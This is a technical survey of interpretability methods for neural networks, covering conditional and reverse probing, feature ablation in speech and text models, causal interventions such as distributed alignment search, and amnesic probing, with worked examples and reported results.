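In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt illustrates the difference with a sentence containing the word "record", which can be a noun or a verb. A baseline probe that sees each word without its context gets 75% of the parts of speech right and fails on the unusual use of "record". A hypothetical representation that encodes only such exceptions gets 25%. The common comparison subtracts the baseline's accuracy from the representation's and gives −50 percentage points, which looks like a failure. The conditional score is +25 points, because the baseline and the representation together get every word right.

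If we measure performance by R², the conditional score for z₂ in the layer h = z₁ is 0.64 − 0.64 = 0, with z₁ as the baseline. The score for z₁ in the same layer is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, with z₂ as the baseline. In the layer h = z₁ + z₂, each variable scores 0.36, because the probe can subtract the known variable from h to recover the other exactly. The unique contributions to that layer were only 0.1, because they are shares of the layer's variance, while the conditional score is a share of the variable's variance.

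Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes predict parts of speech better from ELMo's first layer than from its second because word identity is easier to extract from the first. Hewitt and colleagues used the method to test this explanation. Their baseline was ELMo's input layer, which gives a word the same vector in every context. The scores measure, in bits, how much a linear probe's uncertainty about the part of speech falls.

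| Comparison | First layer | Second layer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perf(h) − Perf(B) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Conditional score | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Word identity therefore accounts for about half of the first layer's advantage. The effect was clearer in RoBERTa, a 12-layer language model. In the common comparison, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available in the input layer fades, while the part the model computes from context persists much deeper. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning on the input layer didn't change the trend across layers.

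The conditional score can also be positive when the layer alone contains no information about z. Suppose the baseline is z + n, where n is independent noise with the same variance as z, and the layer contains only n. The baseline alone gives an R² of 0.5 for z, and adding the layer raises it to 1 because the probe can subtract the noise. The conditional score is therefore 0.5. Reporting Perf(h) as well would show that the layer alone doesn't predict z.

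Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, applied conditional probing to Qwen3-32B, a language model acting as a customer-service agent for a simulated shop. The agent called tools, such as one that looks up an order, and the probe had to predict whether the output of one call supplied an input to a later one. Because the order of the calls also helps predict this, the baseline used five numbers describing their positions. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve.

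| Baseline | Baseline alone | Gain from adding activations |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 0.792 | 0.078 |
| Positions and names of the tools | 0.823 | 0.041 |
| Positions, with activations from an untrained copy | 0.792 | −0.053 |

The gain over position had a 95% confidence interval of 0.032 to 0.127, so the activations contain information that position doesn't. Adding the tools' names to the baseline roughly halved the gain, which shows how much a conditional score depends on which rival variables the researcher includes. The untrained copy's negative score probably reflects overfitting, since there were 1,129 pairs of calls and 10,240 activations per pair. With unlimited data, extra inputs could never make the best probe worse.

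### How much the baseline leaves to explain

The conditional score for z₁ is 0.36, which is all the variance that the baseline z₂ left unexplained. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) divides the gain by the headroom, defined as the best R² obtainable from the full input minus the best R² obtainable from the baseline. In the example, the gain and the headroom are both 0.36, so the layer recovers all the headroom.

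This matters most when comparing scores across datasets. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies of the same effect. To weight the studies correctly, the network had to infer how much the true effect varied between them. Garg probed for the total weight, on a logarithmic scale, with the studies' reported sampling variances as the baseline. When Garg switched to data with more sampling noise, the conditional score fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The layer recovered about 95% of the headroom both times, so the score fell because the noisier studies contained less information about the total weight.

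Garg also calculated how well the text alone could predict the variables in several well-known probing studies. Short sequences of letters from place names predicted the coordinates of places around the world with an R² of 0.61, but published probes on the Llama-2 language models still recovered 63% to 77% of the remaining variance. For locations within New York City, however, the names gave an R² of 0.33, and the published probes gave between 0.22 and 0.36. Probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status were 94% to 98% accurate, but a classifier that used only the words of the conversation was 92% to 98% accurate. The conversations had been written to reveal those attributes, so the probes' accuracy doesn't show whether the model represents them.

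### Correlations in the probe's training data

Even if a layer stores two variables separately, a forward probe trained on examples where they are correlated may learn to use both. This may not affect its accuracy. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows this with two variables, T and N, that are each 0 or 1. The scores T and T + N/2 both perfectly separate examples with T = 1 from examples with T = 0, because the first group always scores at least 1 and the second at most 0.5. But only T + N/2 changes when N changes and T stays the same.

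Klein trained linear probes on restaurant reviews to predict whether the writer liked the service. In one version of the training data, opinions of the food and the service agreed in 90% of the reviews. Klein then tested the probes on pairs of reviews in which a person had reversed the opinion of the food but left the opinion of the service alone. On the language model Qwen2.5-7B, the outputs of probes that were statistically as accurate as the best one shifted by 54% to 83% of the average gap between good and bad service, so these probes were measuring opinions of the food as well as the service.

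When the two opinions were uncorrelated in the training data, the shift for the most accurate probes fell to between 2% and 28%. Klein also found that probes for sentiment in product reviews relied on first-person words such as "I" and "my" when the training data linked them to sentiment, although the two are unrelated in ordinary reviews. A researcher who can't make the variables independent in the training data can instead choose the probe that does best on examples where the variables disagree. For the restaurant reviews, this only reduced the average shift from 69% to 54%, and it lowered the area under the ROC curve by 0.012.

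### Removing one feature set at a time

Shen and colleagues used reverse probes to compare several sets of variables, or features, in models of speech and text. Their main speech model was wav2vec2, which has 12 transformer layers of 768 units and learned from 960 hours of unlabelled audiobook recordings. They compared this base model with a version tuned for speech recognition and another that they tuned themselves to identify speakers. The text model was BERT. Their probes used five feature sets:

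| Feature set | Contents |
|---|---|
| Acoustics | 25 measurements of a short slice of sound, such as loudness and pitch |
| Phonetics | The probability of each possible speech sound, or phone |
| Speaker | One indicator for each speaker |
| Syntax | Part of speech, grammatical relation, depth in the sentence's syntax tree, depth of the whole tree, position in the sentence and sentence length |
| Lexicon | A 100-number vector for each word from fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context |

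They fitted a ridge regression from all the features to the activations, then removed one set of features at a time and refitted it, choosing the penalty again each time. The score was unexplained variance, 1 − R², so the rise after removing a set is that set's unique contribution. The data were about 230,000 slices of speech and 180,000 pieces of text. Repeating the analysis of the base speech model and BERT with ten other random samples gave nearly identical results.

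### Speaker identity in speech models

Forward probes on the base speech model identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy at the best layer and the phone with 70.3%. Both accuracies are averaged over categories so that common ones don't dominate. The higher accuracy for speakers doesn't mean that the model represents them more strongly than phones, because the tasks differ in difficulty and number of categories, and neither accuracy measures a share of the layer's variance.

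The reverse probes gave the opposite ranking. In both the base model and the speech-recognition model, removing the acoustic or phonetic features raised the unexplained variance more than removing speaker identity did. Speaker identity contributed even less in the speech-recognition model, which has to recognise the same words in different voices. A forward probe could still identify speakers from that model's top layers more accurately than always guessing the most common speaker.

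The acoustic features could also explain part of what speaker identity explains, in which case speaker identity's unique contribution would understate its role. Shen and colleagues found that a linear classifier could identify only 6% of speakers from the acoustic features, compared with about 0.4% for guessing, and took this as a sign of little overlap. But low accuracy doesn't rule out a substantial overlap in something like pitch. With about 250 speakers, knowing whether a voice was male or female would only raise the accuracy of guessing to about 0.8%.

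The model tuned to identify speakers was very different. In its last four layers, the full set of features explained most of the variance. From about layer 7 onwards, removing acoustics or phonetics made almost no difference, but removing speaker identity left nearly all the variance unexplained. Probes could still read phones from the top layers with non-trivial accuracy. The team tuned this model on the same 100 hours of recordings they used for the probes, so the speaker indicators were the categories the network had learned to output. Speaker identity might contribute less for unfamiliar voices.

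### Syntax beyond word identity

Because a forward probe for parts of speech may rely on word identity, Shen and colleagues tested whether syntax explained any variance that the lexicon did not. In BERT, the base speech model and the speech-recognition model, removing the lexicon reduced the explained variance more than removing syntax did. But removing syntax always reduced it too, and both reductions were larger in BERT than in the speech models. The team concluded that word identity alone can't account for these models' syntactic information.

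BERT adds a code for position to its input, and the syntax set includes the word's position and the length of the sentence, so some of the unique contribution could come from position rather than grammar. Removing those two features separately would settle this.

The other reason is that fastText vectors are an imperfect substitute for word identity. In the team's check, the vectors predicted part of speech with only 63% accuracy, and a list of each word's most common part of speech would do considerably better. Part-of-speech labels can therefore get credit for information about words that the vectors miss.

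*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) demonstrates this problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days and are otherwise unrelated. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced their correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of the heat left a correlation of 0.33, because only 40% of the variance in the ratings reflected the actual temperature. In 10,000 repetitions with 120 observations each, controlling for the ratings left a statistically significant correlation 92% of the time. A larger sample makes this error more likely, because the leftover correlation is easier to detect.

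The error can even reverse which of two variables appears to contribute more. Suppose again that the layer is h = z₁, but the researcher has only a noisy measurement of z₁, and z₁ accounts for 40% of the measurement's variance. The measurement alone explains 0.40 of the layer's variance, z₂ alone explains 0.64, and together they explain 0.71. The unique contribution of z₂ is now 0.31 and that of the measured z₁ is 0.07, even though the layer depends only on z₁. For syntax, replacing the fastText vectors with an indicator for each word would give a stricter test, but it would need many examples of each word.

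### Shuffling instead of removing

Removing a feature set also reduces the number of predictors, which could affect the score even if the features were meaningless. To check this, Shen and colleagues shuffled the rows of a feature set, which kept the number of predictors the same but meant the values no longer matched the activations. In the base model and the speaker-identification model, the results closely followed those from removal, so the number of predictors alone doesn't explain the contributions.

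Shuffling gives the same answer as removal only if the researcher refits the probe afterwards. In the layer h = z₁ + z₂, the fitted probe has a coefficient of 1 for each variable. If the researcher shuffles z₁ and keeps the coefficients fixed, the error has variance 2, compared with 3.6 for the layer, so R² falls by 0.56. If the researcher refits the probe, it can use z₂ to predict most of z₁'s contribution, and R² falls by only 0.1. Conditional permutation needs no refitting and shuffles only the part of z₁ that z₂ can't predict. That part has variance 0.36, so the error has variance 0.72 and R² falls by 0.2, twice the unique contribution.

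Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*, used conditional permutation with a different kind of reverse probe. Instead of predicting activations, their model predicts how far apart two sentences are in a layer. In its simplest form, it is

(predicted distance)² = Σ_f w_f d_f,

where d_f is 1 if the sentences differ on feature f and 0 if they don't, and the weights w_f can't be negative. In one set of short sentences, the four most important features were whether the sentence was a question, the type of subject, the tense, and the grammatical person of the subject. A forward probe could read each of them perfectly from every layer of BERT, so it couldn't distinguish the layers. The distance model could. Tense mattered most in layer 5, and person became statistically significant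 only from layer 7. In an untrained BERT, the importance of each feature stayed roughly constant across layers.

### The size of a feature set

Some feature sets describe their subject in more detail than others, and shuffling can't correct for this. Shen and colleagues tested the effect of detail by reducing the 100-number word vectors to their leading principal components and refitting the probes on the base speech model. With 25 components, as many as there are acoustic measurements, the lexicon kept about 57% of its original contribution on average. With 10, it kept about 29%. The words were the same each time, so the lexicon's measured contribution depends heavily on how fully the vectors describe them.

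This weakens the finding that the lexicon contributes more than syntax, because a richer description of syntax might have narrowed the gap. It matters less for the finding on speaker identity, because the speaker set had about 250 indicators, ten times as many columns as the acoustic set, and still contributed less in the base model.

Comparing one feature set across models is safer than comparing different sets within a model. The word vectors contain the same 100 numbers for every model, so the number of features can't explain why they contribute more in one model than in another. But a unique contribution is a share of the layer's total variance, so it can differ between layers even when the amount of variance is the same. If speaker identity accounts for 10 units of variance in two layers with totals of 50 and 100, its share is 20% in the first and 10% in the second. The amount is therefore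 worth reporting too, if the activations have comparable scales.

*What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (2024) uses the importance of every feature in the distance model as a profile of a layer. Two layers with similar profiles separate sentences by similar features, even if the distances differ.

Shen and colleagues repeated their comparisons on a wider set of 12 models, including larger ones and other architectures. Tuning for speech recognition had similar effects across them, but the effects of tuning for speaker identification varied. Speaker identity dominated the team's own version of wav2vec2 tuned for that task, while a publicly available version looked much like the base model. The public model was trained on a different collection of voices, and its tuning procedure may also have differed, so the task a model was tuned for doesn't by itself determine how much of the model's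 variance a feature explains.

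## Testing whether the network uses the variable

Forward and reverse R² depend only on the saved activations and the values of the variable, so both scores would stay the same if someone cut every connection out of the layer. Neither score can therefore show that the rest of the network uses the variable.

A network's natural activations and outputs don't always determine how editing a layer would change the output. Suppose a layer has two units, h₁ and h₂, that both always equal z, and the output is h₁, h₂ or 3h₁ − 2h₂. The output is z in all three cases, but raising h₁ by 1 changes it by 1, 0 or 3. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this. If an edit moves the activations in a direction in which they never naturally vary, no statistic of the natural activations and outputs can determine its effect, unless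 one already knows a good deal about how the network responds. They also removed single features from language models and tried to predict whether the output would rise or fall. Predictions from a linear probe were correct in 17% to 35% of cases, and predictions from the network's gradients in 91% to 97%. The probe read only the last position, so it predicted no effect for features active only at earlier positions, which may be why it was right less than half the time.

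### Five interventions and their predictions

An intervention changes the activations of one layer during a run and lets the later layers finish the calculation. If the output is Y = g(X, I) and the edit changes I to I′ without changing X, the output should become g(X, I′). In the slope task, a sequence with w = 0.5 and a final x of 0.7 gives 0.35, so changing the layer's w to −0.5 should give −0.35. If the network multiplies y₁ by the ratio of the x values instead, the output should stay at 0.35, even if a probe can read w. An output between the two could mean that the network has another copy of w, or that the edit changed w too little.

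In the table, z is the variable's current value, z′ is its new value, β contains the forward weights, a contains the reverse coefficients, b contains the reverse constants, and v is a unit vector.

| Intervention | New activations | Output if the network uses z |
|---|---|---|
| Shift along the forward probe's direction | h + β(z′ − z)/‖β‖² | g(X, z′) |
| Shift by the reverse coefficients | h + a(z′ − z) | g(X, z′) |
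| Replace with the reverse prediction | az′ + b | g(X, z′), if the later layers need nothing else from h |
| Swap one component with a source input | h + (v·h_source − v·h)v | The answer for the source's z |
| Erase the variable | h without the directions that predict z | A less accurate answer |

If the network doesn't use z, the two shifts and the swap should leave the output unchanged, provided they alter nothing else the network uses. Replacement and erasure can still damage the output, because they may remove other information.

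The forward shift is the smallest change to h that moves the probe's reading by z′ − z. For several variables, it becomes (Wᵀ)⁺(z′ − z), where W has a column of forward weights for each variable and ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. The second shift, which uses the reverse probe, then becomes A(z′ − z).

The forward and reverse shifts can differ a lot. Take the earlier layer with h₁ = z + n and h₂ = n, where n is noise. The forward weights are (1, −1) and the reverse coefficients are (1, 0). To raise z by 1, the forward shift adds (0.5, −0.5) and the reverse shift adds (1, 0), which is how the layer would change if z really rose by 1. If the next layer computes h₁ − h₂, its output rises by 1 after either shift. If it uses only h₁, its output rises by 0.5 after the forward shift and by 1 after the reverse shift.

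The reverse shift keeps n, the part of the activations that z doesn't explain. Replacement sets the layer to (z′, 0) and discards n. If the reverse R² is 0.2, replacement discards 80% of the layer's variance, so a failure may provide little evidence about z. Success is strong evidence that the later layers need only z from those activations. The harmonic oscillator study described later also edits activations with a reverse probe.

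A researcher can do a swap without knowing z, as long as they have a second input with a different value of z. But the swap copies everything that varies along the chosen direction. In the example, swapping h₁ copies the source's noise as well as its z, whereas adding a(z′ − z) doesn't copy the noise.

### Distributed alignment search

Instead of taking the direction from a probe, a researcher can learn it from the interventions themselves. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) for this purpose. The researcher starts with a hypothetical algorithm and calculates what it would output if one intermediate variable had its value from a source input while everything else came from a base input. DAS then rotates the layer's axes, swaps some of the rotated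 coordinates between the two runs, and rotates back:

h_new = R⁻¹[(I − D)R h_base + D R h_source],

where R is the rotation, I the identity matrix and D selects the coordinates to swap. Gradient descent adjusts R, with the network's own weights fixed, to make the outputs match the algorithm's. The score is the share of swaps that give the algorithm's answer, known as interchange intervention accuracy.

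Geiger and colleagues trained a network to judge whether the objects match in both of two pairs or in neither. The answer is true for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and false for (A, B, C, C). The obvious algorithm first decides whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two results. In the first layer of a 16-unit network, DAS found directions for these two intermediate variables with 100% accuracy, whereas the best match with individual units reached 73%. The alternative hypothesis that the layer stores the first object's identity reached 52%, hardly better than guessing.

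A successful swap doesn't prove that the layer has already computed the variable. In a second experiment, BERT had to decide whether one sentence implied another that differed from it by a single word. In layer 9, swapping the supposed representation of whether one word implied the other worked every time. But a second rotation split that representation into parts that stored the identities of the words, and swapping a word's identity worked 97% to 98% of the time. Later layers could therefore have worked out the relation from the words. The same test failed on the equality network, with an accuracy of about 51%, which supports the view that the network had computed equality.

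DAS also needs a random-initialisation baseline. When Geiger and colleagues applied it to untrained networks, it scored above chance once the hidden layer was far wider than the 16-number input. The researcher must also choose how many coordinates to swap. A later version, Boundless DAS (*Interpretability at Scale*, 2023), learns this number.

### Why accurate probes can fail to steer

In November 2026, Emneby and colleagues compared the directions found by least squares, ridge regression and DAS. In their formula from earlier, a forward probe's weight on a principal component is the component's covariance with z divided by (its variance + α/n), where n is the number of inputs and the ridge penalty α is 0 for least squares. A component unrelated to z still has a small covariance with it in any finite sample, typically about σ_vσ_z/√n, where σ_v and σ_z are the standard deviations of the component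 and z. Least squares divides this by σ_v², so the weight is about σ_z/(σ_v√n), which grows without limit as σ_v shrinks.

Suppose n is 10,000, z has variance 1, and the network reads z from a component with variance 1 whose covariance with z is 0.9. Least squares gives this component a weight of 0.9. Suppose it also gives a weight of about 10 to an unrelated component with a standard deviation of 0.001. A forward shift meant to raise z by 1 then moves the first component by only 0.9/(0.9² + 10²) = 0.009, although a real increase of 1 in z would move it by 0.9. With α = 100, the weights become 0.89 and 0.001, and the shift moves the first component by 1.1.

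The first test used a four-layer transformer trained on symbols from a three-state hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The best way to predict the next symbol is to track the probability of each state, and Emneby and colleagues probed for these probabilities. They used every sequence of up to eight symbols, weighted by its probability, so the data had no sampling error. They then used the pseudoinverse to shift the activations towards 496 combinations of state probabilities, and compared the transformer's predictions with the correct ones.

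The second test used Llama-2-7B, a language model, and 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. The prompt gave a name followed by "was born in 19", so the next digit was the decade. The probes predicted the year of birth from layer 8's 4,096 activations at the end of the name. The team swapped one component between two people and compared the model's average predicted decade with the birth decade of the person the component came from.

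Both losses in the table are mean squared errors. The ridge results are for the penalty with the lowest intervention loss. The DAS probe loss comes from a regression on the directions that DAS found.

| Network | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov transformer | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
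| | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The least-squares probes gave the best predictions but were the least effective for steering. On Llama, a loss of 13.7 is what one would get without intervening. The years were scaled to variance 1, so the forward R² on the fitted data was 0.93 for least squares and 0.31 for the DAS direction, yet only the DAS direction had a substantial effect. The ridge probes used intervention results only to choose the penalty, but ended up within 30° of the DAS direction. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would be almost at right angles.

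Held-out data revealed the problem on Llama, where the least-squares loss rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on new people while the ridge loss rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. They didn't reveal it on the hidden Markov transformer, where the least-squares probe predicted unseen sequences about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe but still had no effect. A single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. Since the data were exhaustive, that component's covariance with the target was not due to chance in sampling, but the team doesn't explain what caused it.

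Components that have no effect individually might have one together, so the team ran DAS on only the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights in Llama. They found no direction that changed the output. The best ridge probe gave little weight to Llama's first principal component, which had a variance of 25,570, so ridge regression does not simply pick the direction with the most variance.

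The evidence for regularisation is good, but the interventions only halved the loss on Llama, and the study tested only one language model. The theory also doesn't cover classifiers, which most probes are. The team fitted and scored the directions on the same data, which favours DAS because it optimises the intervention loss directly. But choosing among about a dozen ridge penalties couldn't plausibly explain the fall from 13.7 to 7.1.

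As α grows, differences in variance between components matter less, and the ridge weights become proportional to the components' covariances with z. The reverse coefficients are those covariances divided by the variance of z, so the ridge direction approaches the reverse probe's direction. On Llama, however, the ridge direction was closest to DAS at an intermediate penalty and moved away from it as α increased further. This may be because of the dominant component, which has a variance of 25,570. With 8,000 people, sampling error alone would give it a covariance of about √25,570/√8,000 = 1.8 with birth year, nearly the maximum possible for a direction with a variance of 3.8. A swap along the reverse direction could then mostly copy that component. Adding a(z′ − z) instead would avoid this, because it would move the component by only 1.8 per standard deviation of birth year, while the component's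 own standard deviation is 160.

### A reverse fit inside language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested a reverse probe by replacement. They studied how three language models with 6 to 8 billion weights add two numbers between 0 and 99. Their hypothesis was that the activations for a number a lie on a generalised helix, a weighted sum of a and

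cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The period of 10 follows the last digit, and the period of 2 distinguishes odd from even numbers. They fitted the nine coefficients for each direction by linear regression on the first 100 principal components, then converted the result back to the full activations.

To test the fit, they ran the model on a different sum, a′ + b, and replaced the activations at the first number with the helix's prediction for a. If the model uses the helix, its answer should move towards a + b. They measured how much the replacement raised the logit of a + b (its score before the softmax function turns scores into probabilities) and averaged the rise over 100 pairs of prompts. The table shows the largest average rise at any layer of GPT-J, the model they studied most closely.

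| Replacement | a + b | a − 23 | a ÷ 5, rounded down | a × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activations for a | 8.34 | 7.45 | 5.48 | 7.86 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 7.05 | 4.55 | 5.16 |
| Helix without the linear term | 6.83 | 6.52 | 4.25 | 4.85 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 | 6.16 | 5.24 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.55 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the actual activations, compared with 73% for nine principal components. No linear reverse probe with nine predictors can explain more variance than nine principal components, so the helix did better without explaining more variance. This is good evidence that it captured what the model uses for addition. For division and multiplication, the principal components did better, so the helix misses something the model uses for those tasks.

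The helix also worked for numbers left out of the fit, whereas a helix fitted to the numbers in a random order did not. Removing the helix's directions from the activations hurt addition about as much as removing the whole layer. Replacement was a fair test here because GPT-J's activations at each position depend only on the text up to that position. At the first number, that text is just the number and a fixed instruction, so replacement could not discard information about other inputs.

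Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models rotate the helices for a and b to produce one for a + b, like adding hours on a clock. At some layers, a helix in a + b reproduced the effect of GPT-J's activations at the last position better than 27 principal components did. The helix fit Llama 3.1 8B less well at that position, and that model may use other methods too. The researchers also couldn't isolate the step where GPT-J combines the two helices, so the evidence is stronger for the variables than for the calculation that connects them.

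### Erasing a variable

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing that property from its final activations and measuring how well BERT could still predict words. The method fits a linear classifier for the property, removes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats this until a new classifier does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

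Removing one direction often isn't enough to remove z. In the layer with h₁ = z + n and h₂ = n, removing the forward direction (1, −1) leaves both units equal to n + z/2, from which a new probe still predicts z with an R² of 0.2. A second round removes everything left, including n. Subtracting az, the part predicted by the reverse probe, instead removes z completely and leaves n in both units.

Elazar and colleagues therefore compared each result with the removal of equally many random directions. BERT's word accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

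| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed, out of 768 | Word accuracy after erasing (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
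| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well, but erasing this information didn't harm word prediction. So the final prediction step apparently doesn't use it, though earlier layers might. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of erasure. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because erasing them removes 738 directions, and removing any 738 directions ruins the predictions.

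Erasure also fails if the variable is inseparable from the input. Lepori and colleagues trained a transformer to compute the remainder when a² + b is divided by 113. This task doesn't require b², but erasing b² lowered the transformer's accuracy. Linear probes decode b² from the identity of b, so erasing the information they use also removes b.

An alternative, circuit probing, looks for the weights that compute a variable. It learns which weights in one attention or perceptron layer to keep so that the output vectors cluster by the variable's value. A classifier then has to recognise the value, given one example of each value. For b², it scored 54.9%, close to the 50% expected by chance, whereas an ordinary linear probe scored 100%. The researcher can then switch off the selected weights and see what fails. In a transformer trained on two tasks, switching off the weights for a variable needed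 only in the first task cut accuracy to 3.2% on that task but left it at 28.1% on the other. Switching off the weights for a variable that both tasks needed cut accuracy to below 4% on both. Circuit probing can't set a variable to a new value, so it can't test whether the output changes to g(X, I′).

### Dormant pathways

An intervention can produce exactly the predicted output through a route that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network whose hidden units h₁, h₂ and h₃ equal x, 0 and x, and whose output is 2h₂ + h₃. The output equals x and comes entirely from h₃, since h₁ varies with x but isn't connected to the output, and h₂ is connected but always 0.

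If we swap the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run on 3 into a run on 1, the activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, as if the network had read x from the first two units. A forward probe along this direction also has an R² of 1. However, the output changes because the swap uses the variation in the disconnected unit to switch on the dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then breaks off as John hands something to someone, the model continues with "Mary". They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which name comes first. In one perceptron layer, swapping the direction they found removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, but swapping the whole layer slightly increased the preference. When they removed the part of the direction that couldn't affect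 the output, its effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, as its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

The distinction between misleading and genuine directions isn't always clear. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the axes of the three-unit network would make the misleading direction look like the genuine one, and other researchers dispute their interpretation of GPT-2. The comparison with the whole layer is still a useful check. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, recommend it for every learned direction, because copying the whole state involves no training.

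They also explain how swapping part of a layer can have a larger effect than swapping the whole layer. For small changes, the effects of parts at right angles add up to the effect of the whole, so this happens only if the rest of the layer moves the output in the opposite direction. In the network with output 3h₁ − 2h₂, swapping h₁ alone has three times the effect of swapping both units. DAS tends to find such directions when its training rewards ever larger effects. In one test on film reviews, the learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Training DAS to match a target effect removed most of the excess. Emneby and colleagues trained DAS to match the source person's decade, so their results should be less prone to exaggerated effects.

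Even simple swaps can create activations that no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give the example of activations that fill a disc of radius r. Taking one coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the other from (0, r) can give (r, r), which lies outside the disc. They found that three common methods, including Boundless DAS, produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones. Such differences are harmless if the later layers ignore them, but they can also activate a hidden pathway or change behaviour that the researcher didn't test.

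### Edits that move correlated variables

A reverse shift can also move a variable the researcher didn't intend to change. Suppose a layer's two units are z₁ and z₂, each with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the output depends only on z₁. A reverse probe for z₂ alone has coefficients (0.8, 1). Using it to raise z₂ by 1 also raises z₁ by 0.8, so the output changes even though it doesn't depend on z₂. Fitting the reverse probe on both variables gives z₂ the coefficients (0, 1), and the output then stays the same. This works only if the researcher includes the other variable in the fit. Checking the size of the output change is a more general safeguard, because a change caused by the shift in z₁ needn't match the one predicted under the hypothesis about z₂.

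### Causal activations that are hard to decode

Researchers who use probes to decide where to intervene can miss activations that matter. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that many probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions, and accuracy doesn't show which of these, if any, the network uses. In the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, the direction with the strongest effect separated prompts for two tasks with only 54% accuracy, according to *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026). Random directions averaged 82.5%, because the tasks' wording differed so much that almost any direction separated them.

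An effect on the output doesn't identify the variable either. In Huang and Chang's object-counting transformer, middle-layer activations at the objects were hard to decode but affected the predicted count. When Huang and Chang copied one of these activations from an image of three objects into a run on an image of one, the prediction rose to 2 but never to 3. If the activation had stored the total, the prediction should have been 3. The activation evidently carried something that affects the count, but the swap alone doesn't show what.

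## A full test: how small transformers predict a harmonic oscillator

Kantamneni and colleagues wanted to know how a transformer predicts the motion of a weight on a spring, which physicists can calculate by several standard numerical methods. They combined forward probes, reverse probes and interventions into four criteria for deciding whether a network uses a particular method. They developed the criteria on the slope task, then applied them to the harder spring problem. *How Do Transformers Model Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024), the later journal version, reports the same results.

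### The four criteria

Let g be a method and I its intermediate variable. The criteria are:

1. If the network uses g, its activations should encode I.
2. If the network uses g, it should make better predictions when it encodes I better.
3. The network uses g if and only if I explains almost all the variance in some layer.
4. The network uses g if and only if changing I to I′ in the activations changes the output from g(X, I) to g(X, I′).

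Forward probes test the first two criteria, reverse probes test the third, and interventions test the fourth. Kantamneni and colleagues call the first two correlational, the third weak causal evidence and the fourth strong causal evidence. The first two criteria are only necessary conditions, so a network can meet both without using g. The last two are much stronger because "if and only if" makes each of them necessary and sufficient.

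*How Do Transformers "Do" Math?* (Kantamneni, Kim and colleagues), a companion paper on the slope task, explains the second criterion. The network receives the last x exactly, so if it calculates y = wx, the error in y should depend mainly on how accurately it represents w. The paper adds that finding the calculation in the network's weights would be the best proof. That takes a long time, whereas the criteria let researchers test many candidate methods quickly.

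### Results on the slope task

The 25 transformers had a single attention head and took plain numbers as input. They also made good predictions for slopes between 0.75 and 1 in absolute value, steeper than any in their training data.

Most of the larger models encoded w linearly, and the encoding was often best in an attention layer. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that attention combines estimates of w from all the earlier pairs. The data had no noise, so a single pair determines w exactly. The models still improved with more pairs, which suggests that their estimates from single pairs were imprecise.

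On the second criterion, models that encoded w better generally predicted better, with one outlier. The encoding and the predictions also improved together within a sequence, but this is weaker evidence, because seeing more points could improve both even if the network didn't use w.

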